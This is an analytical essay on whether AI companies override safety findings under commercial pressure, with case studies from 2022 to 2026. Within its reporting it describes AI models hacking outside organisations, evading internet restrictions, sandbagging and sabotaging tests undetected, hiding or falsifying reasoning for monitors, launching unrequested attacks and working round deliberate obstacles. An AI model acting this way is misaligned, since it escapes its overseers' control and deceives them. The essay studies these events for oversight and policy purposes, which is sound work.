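Shareholders have little power to force a launch. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A six-week hold after an alarming test would easily satisfy this duty, because under Delaware law directors meet it if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve.

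Public-benefit corporation law doesn't require directors to hold back a dangerous model. They could weigh the interests the law tells them to balance and still decide to launch. Only shareholders can sue them for balancing badly, so an outsider harmed by the model could not bring that claim. Public-benefit status therefore protects cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide freedom to delay a product, so the status makes less difference than its name suggests.

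Voting rights protect Anthropic's managers further. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Amazon has invested $13 billion but has neither votes nor a board seat. Shareholders who dislike a hold can sell, which will lower the share price, but they can't replace the board. They would also struggle to claim that Anthropic had misled them, since it warned them about pauses in its S-1.

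The founders and staff who make the decisions also own shares. Each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares at the flotation, worth about $280 million at the final price of $83. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 23,648,646 shares for sale by existing holders, which is exactly the founders' combined total. So under that plan the founders were the only insiders selling, and other employees' wealth still depended on the share price.

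Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the flotation made thousands of those employees millionaires. They can't all sell at once, though. The S-1 sets out about 23 possible dates or events on which holders may become free to sell some of their shares. An employee with 100,000 shares held $9.7 million worth at the first day's closing price, and would lose nearly $1 million if news of a hold lowered the price by 10% the week before one of those dates. Most people would notice a loss that size, including people who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI.

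The founders' position is a little better because they may sell or give away 98% of their shares before losing their say over the controlling vote, and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80%. A founder who did so would keep the power to order a hold and have much less to lose from it. Until then, the founders have the final say and are also among those with the most money at stake.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the flotation, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Eleven days later he announced the delay to the next training run. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and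 notes that the company's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. If he is right, Anthropic has sold shares to investors whose expectations a long pause would disappoint. But the money it raised, $107.3 billion including a private placement, also makes a pause easier to afford, as Amodei stressed on the day of the flotation. How long that remains true depends on how quickly the company commits the money to more computing capacity.

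### Checking a contract before anyone signs it

Most of the pressure in the nine-day case comes from decisions the company made months or years earlier. Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts. This review could reduce the pressure, but how much depends on which contracts the Officer sees. A review limited to customer agreements would miss the Broadcom notes, whose revenue conditions could penalise a hold more heavily than any customer could.

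The Officer should look for contract and loan terms that make a safety decision more expensive than necessary. The most obvious is a fixed delivery date for an untested model. Others are a discount if the model arrives with filters, a customer's right to the least restricted version, and a loan that becomes more expensive after one weak quarter. The company could ask customers for a clause that lets it delay, limit or withdraw a model on safety grounds and supply an older one at the older price. It could ask lenders to extend the deadline for a revenue target by the length of any hold. Lenders would want something in return, perhaps a slightly higher interest rate from the start. The company would then be paying for its caution before anyone has a launch to protect.

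The size of the compute commitments is harder to fix by careful drafting. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A developer with $70.7 billion due in a year would need about $35 billion in reserve to cover computing alone for six months without revenue. At the average rate for the following years, it would need nearly $60 billion. Anthropic has that much. A developer that doesn't should buy less capacity, or buy more of it under contracts it can cancel.

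With nine days left, the company can't renegotiate its contracts or financing. But its lawyers can read the three customer contracts in an afternoon and work out what a late or restricted model would cost, and its finance staff can check whether a delay would breach a loan condition. The chief executive would then have a figure for the cost of waiting, which may well be lower than the one people have been quoting in meetings.

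## Releases under pressure from 2023 to 2025

A company that could delay a release may still go ahead with it. Many critics of the AI industry believe that companies regularly release models before they are ready because of deadlines and rivals. They cite a handful of cases, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Some of these cases are serious, but the evidence for several is incomplete, and what the companies gave up under pressure varies a lot.

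### Four conditions for an override

To show that a release was an override, an outsider needs evidence of four things:

1. A safety finding, rule or warning existed before the decision.
2. It called for a hold, or at least for more time.
3. The company released the model anyway, or changed the rule.
4. The reason was commercial.

The first condition guards against hindsight, because any launch that goes wrong looks reckless afterwards. The second is needed because many people who raise warnings ask for something less than a delay, such as an extra filter. The fourth is the hardest to prove, because launch dates usually have several causes and executives rarely write down that they put sales ahead of safety. A launch date that leaders fixed before testing began is about the strongest evidence available.

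A release can meet all four conditions without being dangerous, for example if a company skips a week of tests on a model that turns out to be harmless. So it matters whether the company cut testing time, published a safety report late, changed a rule, or released a model it knew to be dangerous. The last would be by far the worst, and it is what the company in the nine-day case is tempted to do.

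### GPT-4 in India and the launch of Bing

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. The New Yorker investigated the episode in April 2026. The test bypassed the board, and OpenAI had advised against it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

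OpenAI's directors were slow to find out. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the magazine's account, in which an employee took one director, McCauley, aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the safety panel had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned the panel had approved only one.

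Microsoft's account of its testing in India changed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, using "earlier models". According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later denied having tested GPT-4 in India and then confirmed it.

The India test clearly meets the first three conditions, since a rule required a review and Microsoft didn't wait for one. The motive is less clear, because although Microsoft had an obvious interest in trying the new version of Bing it was building on real users, a team that was careless about procedure would have left the same evidence.

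After Microsoft publicly launched its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered the misbehaving chatbot months earlier. Microsoft therefore had a chance to learn about the problem before most of the world saw it.

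OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against releasing a Bing chatbot built on an unfinished GPT-4 too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Dixit (2023) in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* reports that OpenAI cautioned that reducing inaccurate and strange answers might take time, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft limited the chatbot's responses after its outbursts.

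Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended this way of working at the time. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he said, in an interview quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A company can reasonably correct strange answers as users report them, but this would be a terrible way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

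OpenAI's warning may have been partly self-interested, because Bing's chatbot competed with ChatGPT. Still, the warning called for more time, and Microsoft launched without taking that time. Competition with Google is the most likely reason, though this is also an inference.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The best-documented case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, which The Washington Post investigated two months later. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders had set a May launch date, and staff were invited to a launch party before testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

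A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave a fuller account of the same weeks. He had seen in April that time would be short, and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

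He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

OpenAI's fallback plan makes the launch look less reckless than the party suggests. The company had decided in advance what to do with a bad result, so it could have kept its launch date without releasing the newest version. A company nine days from launch could do the same if it has an earlier version without the dangerous ability. But the plan depended on somebody recognising a bad result within days, with the launch already booked.

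Some outside testing also continued after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on successive versions of the model from early March until late June. Their last results could help OpenAI improve the product, but came too late to affect the decision to launch it.

The evidence of deadline pressure is good, and staff objected. The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because the team member who defended the tests accepted the one-week schedule, and many of the employees who complained expected the model to pass. OpenAI probably cut testing time to meet a commercial deadline, but the Post did not report that anyone had found the model dangerous.

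Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future, far more capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. Researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The allocation of computing power wasn't a release decision, so the four conditions don't apply to it. But a safety team that is short of computing power will find fewer problems, which leaves fewer findings for anyone to override.

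### Days instead of months for o3

After GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing. Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. One of them was o3, which OpenAI released later that month. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. According to the sources cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

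A current tester called OpenAI's cuts to safety testing "reckless" and said more powerful models required more caution. Some researchers said OpenAI was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety and relied on automated tools and tests of "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

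The newspaper's comparison with GPT-4, which had six months of testing, probably exaggerates the change a little. Testers had to invent many of their methods for GPT-4 and could reuse them later, and automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight. But automation saves much less time on the tests that matter most for biological weapons, such as trials that measure how much a model helps real people. Testing a near-final version is also quick but can miss an ability that the last stage of training adds.

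Many outlets repeated this story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. The investigation did have eight sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind. If the sources were right, testers had asked for more time and OpenAI went ahead with the release because of competition. OpenAI had promised more time without saying how much, so it is hard to say exactly what rule it broke. As with GPT-4o, the complaint was about the tests, not about a danger that the tests had found.

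### Safety reports that came late

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, and published no safety report for weeks. The first version of the report, published in April, was short on detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Google DeepMind and other companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and a White House spokeswoman said these covered both independent testing and public transparency.

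Google may have finished the tests before launch and been slow to write the report. But the delay prevents outsiders from challenging the results while the company could still change its mind about the launch, and a hospital deciding whether to use the model can't read the results until the report is published.

In an earlier case that got less attention, OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-4o on August 8, 2024, nearly three months after the launch and a longer delay than Google's. There is no public evidence that the findings in either report should have stopped the release, or that either company delayed its report to protect sales. Both companies fell short on transparency, but publishing a report late does not amount to overriding a safety finding.

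### Anthropic's rule change before Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its level 3 security standard. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

Anthropic gives a separate reason for each of the two dangers the security standard covers. For chemical and biological weapons, it fears that many people will get access to an unguarded model. It thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, it mainly fears that an AI system will sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

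The first reason is partly valid, because one good jailbreak can spread to thousands of people within hours. But a thief who publishes a stolen model also gives everyone an unguarded copy, and Anthropic can't withdraw it. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so protection against outsiders partly depends on limiting what employees can do. The exclusion could also cover many people, since it depends on who has access to the systems that process the model's weights. Outsiders don't know how many employees have that access.

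Outsiders also can't see whether Anthropic already met the old rule on May 13, which determines whether that rule called for a hold. If Anthropic met it, the change made no difference to the launch. If it did not, changing the rule spared the company from having to delay the model or protect it with interim measures. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its launch date, but there is no direct evidence of this. A company about to apply a standard for the first time also has an innocent reason to read it closely and correct what seems wrong.

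On the day of the launch, Obsolete also argued that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise without clearly saying so. The company had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered early-warning tests.

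Anthropic announced the change in its list of revisions in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in distinct levels. This was two months before the launch, so a last-minute rewrite is less likely here than with the security standard. The new commitment was still weaker than the 2023 one.

Of these cases, Claude Opus 4 comes closest to the release of a model known to be dangerous. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic's modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like COVID. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company began preparing the protections before any of its models needed them. It then applied them to Opus 4 without having established that the model was over the threshold that required them. Opus 4 therefore went on sale with stronger safeguards, though Anthropic had relaxed one requirement at a time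 that suited it.

### OpenAI's "code red"

In a December 2025 memo, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT even if this delayed other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month, probably in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Altman wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which users choose the better of two models' answers.

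The commercial motive is clearer here than in any of the other cases, but Tangermann mentions no safety finding against GPT-5.2 and nobody who asked for a hold on safety grounds. The episode is therefore evidence of competition, but not of OpenAI overriding a safety concern. It does show that OpenAI can change its schedules. The company was willing to postpone advertising and a personal assistant, both of which could have earned it money, to improve ChatGPT. Since its executives can postpone products for competitive reasons, they can also postpone a model for safety reasons.

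The memo also told staff to make better use of signals from users. Tangermann worries that this will make ChatGPT flatter its users. In April 2025, OpenAI had already had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot agree with almost anything a user wrote. According to Obsolete, an employee had boasted days before the withdrawal that the company had never updated the model so quickly. Flattery can seriously harm a person in a mental health crisis. But safety frameworks deal mainly with abilities such as hacking and weapons development, so a company can fully follow its framework and still release a product that causes this harm.

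### What the companies gave up

The seven releases compare as follows. "Inferred" means that a commercial motive is likely but that the public evidence for it is indirect.

| Release | Earlier finding, rule or warning | Called for a hold or more time? | Commercial motive | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint review required | Yes | Inferred | Safety review |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | OpenAI's warning | Yes | Inferred | Time to fix known faults |
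| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff complaints | Partly | Strong: launch date set before testing | Testing time |
| o3, April 2025 | Testers' complaints | Yes, if the sources are right | Reported by anonymous sources | Testing time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Promise of transparency | No | None known | Prompt safety report |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Security standard | Unknown | Timing only | The rule itself |
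| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None known | No | Strong | Nothing known |

GPT-4o and o3 are the most convincing examples of commercial pressure reducing safety work. The India test is the clearest breach of a procedure. In none of the seven cases is a company known to have found a severe danger in its model and released the model without stronger safeguards.

That zero is only partly reassuring, because companies had few chances to do it. Until 2025, most models were too weak for tests to find a dangerous capability. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that could not rule out that year that their new models might help people make biological weapons. All three reported adding safeguards. But even if companies ignored such findings one time in three, there would still be about a 30% chance that all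 three would act on them (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔).

A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete's author in 2024 that voluntary rules work only for a time, and that competition overrides them as AI approaches human abilities. The cases up to 2025 can't disprove this, because they come from the period when the researcher expected the rules to work.

### Why leaks reveal more overrides than holds

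Most of these cases became public because an employee was upset. An employee who sees leaders rush a launch has a reason to call a journalist. If the leaders listen and delay the launch by three weeks, employees have little to complain about, customers who never knew the date don't notice, and the company may prefer not to disclose that it found a problem.

A small calculation shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that companies make *h* quiet holds and *o* overrides, and that the public learns of a share *b* of the holds and a share *a* of the overrides. Overrides then make up this share of the decisions that people hear about:

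(*o* × *a*) / (*o* × *a* + *h* × *b*)

If companies hold back 20 releases and override the decision to hold in 5 other cases, and 5% of the holds and 60% of the overrides leak, the public will hear of one hold and three overrides. It will think that companies give in to pressure three times out of four, when they do so one time in five.

Nobody knows the true values, and holds could instead be more likely than overrides to become public. A company may publicise a hold to make its product sound powerful, which people have suspected since GPT-2. Employees may be afraid to talk about an override. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public. If the public learned of 40% of the holds and only 10% of the overrides in the same example, overrides would make up about 6%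 of the known decisions instead of 20%.

The New Yorker published its account of the India test more than three years after the test, so cases from 2025 may not have been reported yet. Some witnesses also have interests of their own. The magazine drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left OpenAI to found AI companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes. Their memos may be accurate, but a reader should want a second source.

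Five of the seven releases involved OpenAI's models, partly because reporters have studied OpenAI more closely than most of its rivals and its former staff have talked more. None involved xAI or Meta, but this is weak evidence that they are more careful. The first condition requires a finding, a rule or a warning, so a company with vague rules, few tests and no one willing to object will rarely meet it, even if it releases a dangerous model.

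Companies could correct part of this bias by publishing a short list of their delays each year, with the reason for each and the condition that ended it. They would then get credit for delays that would otherwise go unreported. They could wait until a model was on sale or cancelled before listing its delays, which would protect most of their commercial secrets. Outside evaluators with access to the original launch schedules could check that the list was complete and that delays attributed to safety weren't really caused by a lack of chips.

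## How companies decided in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to announce some of their delays, often while the delays were still going on. Their tests were also finding abilities that their rules treated as dangerous, so outsiders could finally see how companies responded to such findings. On the public evidence, no company clearly overrode a finding of severe danger that year. But each company mostly judged for itself when it had done enough to release a model, and some of those judgements look questionable.

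### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

In February, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, without delaying the release. The launch led to the first dispute of the year. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework and, by doing so, California's SB 53. It argued that a model at that level needed safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, and that OpenAI had launched without them.

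OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability.

The framework's general rule is that OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Misconduct by a model that is good at hacking is surely one of those risks, which favours the critics. But "sufficiently" lets OpenAI decide how much protection is enough, so whether the rule required OpenAI to hold the model back depends on a disputed reading. There is also no direct evidence that OpenAI chose its reading to protect the launch. The release is therefore a possible breach, and a weaker case of an override than o3, where testers had asked for more time.

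The critics' worry looked more reasonable by the summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI rewrote its rules for training and testing. It admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring all the training and test runs in which its models used tools.

### GPT-6 Astra, from August 7 to September 3

Astra is the closest real counterpart to the nine-day case. On the evening of August 6, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

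Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the safeguards its framework requires at the Critical level. The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. Eleven days later, a significant number of research tasks were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

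OpenAI did all this because of a doubt, before it reached a firm finding on September 1. A public test was little help, because Astra scored 100% but might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

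OpenAI launched the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. The company in the nine-day case has a third of that time. OpenAI says it delayed "parts of" Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it is unclear how much of the 27 days was delay because the company had not published a launch date. If Astra would otherwise have gone on sale on August 7, the finding cost OpenAI 27 days of sales. If OpenAI had always planned to launch in September, the finding may have cost it very little.

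OpenAI restricted the launch. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security work, such as writing sample attacks. A small group of testers got those functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' harmless work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software would stop.

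### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

OpenAI said that it had to guard against two dangers, criminals using the model and the model acting without permission.

On the first, it tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time:

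1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. But the figure does explain why it needs them.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra also set off about half as many alarms for serious misconduct as Sol.

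These results are less reassuring than they look. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training. The revision also added that an absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, which would have been useful for customers to know at launch.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI answers that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks fewer rules overall. Both points are fair, but the monitoring was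 meant to catch Astra when it does break the rules.

Some researchers blamed the design of Astra, which reportedly does more of its reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date", according to Rediff. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the reporting was confused and the change more limited, though he agreed that monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is fragile and getting worse. Greenblatt asked for an independent assessment, which seems the right way to settle the dispute.

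Outside testers had some access before the launch. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking skills. SecureBio, a nonprofit, found that Astra did better than any earlier model on some biology tests, and about the same as Sol or worse on others. Later in September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, carried out simulated attacks that nobody had requested, and did this much more often than Sol. This is hard to reconcile with the result of OpenAI's cheating test. The set-ups differed, and customers get the version with filters, but I expect a developer's own tests of good conduct to make its model look at least a little better than it is.

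OpenAI followed its framework in the Astra case. The framework called for a hold after a dangerous capability was found, and OpenAI held back until its reviewers were satisfied. That last step is the weak point, because the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk and no outside body had to agree.

### The pauses in training

After the July break-in, OpenAI cut off its research models from tools that could reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, after new security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

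Under one of the new rules, which would be useful in any company, staff are expected to pause the work if a monitor raises its most serious alarm and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false, so staff can pause without first winning an argument about the launch schedule.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber skills. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April for much the same reason, so OpenAI was at most the first to slow a model's development. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

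Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic checked 141,000 test runs and disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's Muse model got into another company's systems during a test run by Irregular, and Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration. Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

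Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay as a reason the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Those concerns may have been the real cause, but his argument gave him an incentive to say so. Without a planned release date or a condition for ending the delay, outsiders can't tell whether the model was just running late.

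OpenAI paused again in late September, stopping training, testing and tool use for its most capable models unless it had granted an exception. Some press reports attributed the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training a few days earlier, and others to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In either case, the controls that had allowed training to restart in August soon proved inadequate.

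### Two launches on September 22

The companies kept releasing models between these pauses. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper and faster versions of Astra. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown only days earlier. Both companies needed returns on huge investments, Chinese developers were undercutting them, and Anthropic was weeks from its stock market listing.

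The commercial motive is as clear here as in OpenAI's "code red" of 2025, but the other conditions for an override are missing. There was no public finding or warning that justified holding back any of the three models. Amodei had asked for slower progress at the frontier, and Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as close to its existing flagship at a 20% lower price. It gave the new model the same safeguards as the flagship. OpenAI added the safety results for Sol and Luna to Astra's system card on launch day, much sooner than it had reported on GPT-4o.

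I don't think this makes the launches exactly hypocritical, because a company can want rules that slow everyone down and still keep pace with its rivals until those rules exist. But lower prices also matter for safety, because they make each attempt at misuse cheaper. And Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 often suspected it was in a test, which made its good results harder to rely on.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in the laboratory

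Six days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and permissions or for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Jain described a trade-off in reducing what OpenAI calls laziness. Customers want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but a more persistent model is also more likely to look for a way round obstacles that are there on purpose, such as a password that the user never gave it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so part of what made it unsafe was also an improvement that customers would have paid for.

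This is the year's clearest case of a company holding back a model. OpenAI judged that a finding about the model's conduct called for a hold, and it withheld the model while a rival's new product was on the market. The fault was a matter of degree, and a company under pressure could easily have described it as acceptable. But OpenAI did have another model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old.

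We know about the decision because the Wall Street Journal reported it, so at least one hold from 2026 became public much as the overrides of earlier years did. OpenAI later released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation. Sol may not share Astra's fault, so its release doesn't by itself show that OpenAI gave in to pressure. It would be more useful to compare the two models' results on the tests that Astra failed.

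### What employees told Axios

On November 24, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

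Employees who understood the dangers told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought their leaders no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic's reply is a good answer to people who want to keep the best models inside the companies, an idea the article also describes, but it doesn't really address the fear about profits.

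Axios had two dozen sources, three times as many as the Financial Times had for its report on o3, so it is unlikely to have found just a couple of disgruntled people. We still can't tell how common the view is, because frightened people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills didn't say how many sources worked at each company, and some of those who described the debate were outside both. Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't check who had seen the test results and who had only heard about them. The headline, which describes models too powerful "to ever release", also goes further than the sources who thought the problem could be fixed.

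The article does not establish that executives overrode staff warnings, because the models in question were still unreleased. Some of the warnings called for a hold, but the employees were predicting what executives would do. Their prediction deserves some weight because they know the executives, and it would be easy to check later if the companies published which models staff had objected to.

### Anthropic's six weeks

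On November 30, Amodei announced a delay that moved the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. According to the essay passage that StanislavKrym quotes, the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and no incident caused the delay.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though that count means little unless we know how many were serious. Moving staff may be a more convincing sign than the six-week delay, because a company can make up a delay by working faster afterwards, but not as easily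 with a hundred fewer people improving its models.

Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the current models remain on sale, so any revenue lost to this delay will be lost months from now, when the next model arrives late. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, WPXI reported. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, which reduces the effect.

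The delay doesn't fit the test for an override, because the model doesn't exist yet and no dangerous capability can have been found in it. Anthropic's pause in releasing some finished frontier models is closer to the nine-day case, because the company is losing sales now. The pause is meant to last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse are better. But the company hasn't published how much they must improve, so the condition is as hard to check as the one it set for Mythos Preview in April.

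Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successors. Unlike a delayed launch, this rule restricts internal deployment. Two weeks is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants in law. It might be long enough to notice that something is badly wrong with a model, but I doubt it is long enough to find out why.

### What made it easier to wait

In each hold whose details are public, the company had something else to sell.

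| What the company held back | For how long | What it could still sell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 27 days from the first announcement | GPT-5.6 Sol |
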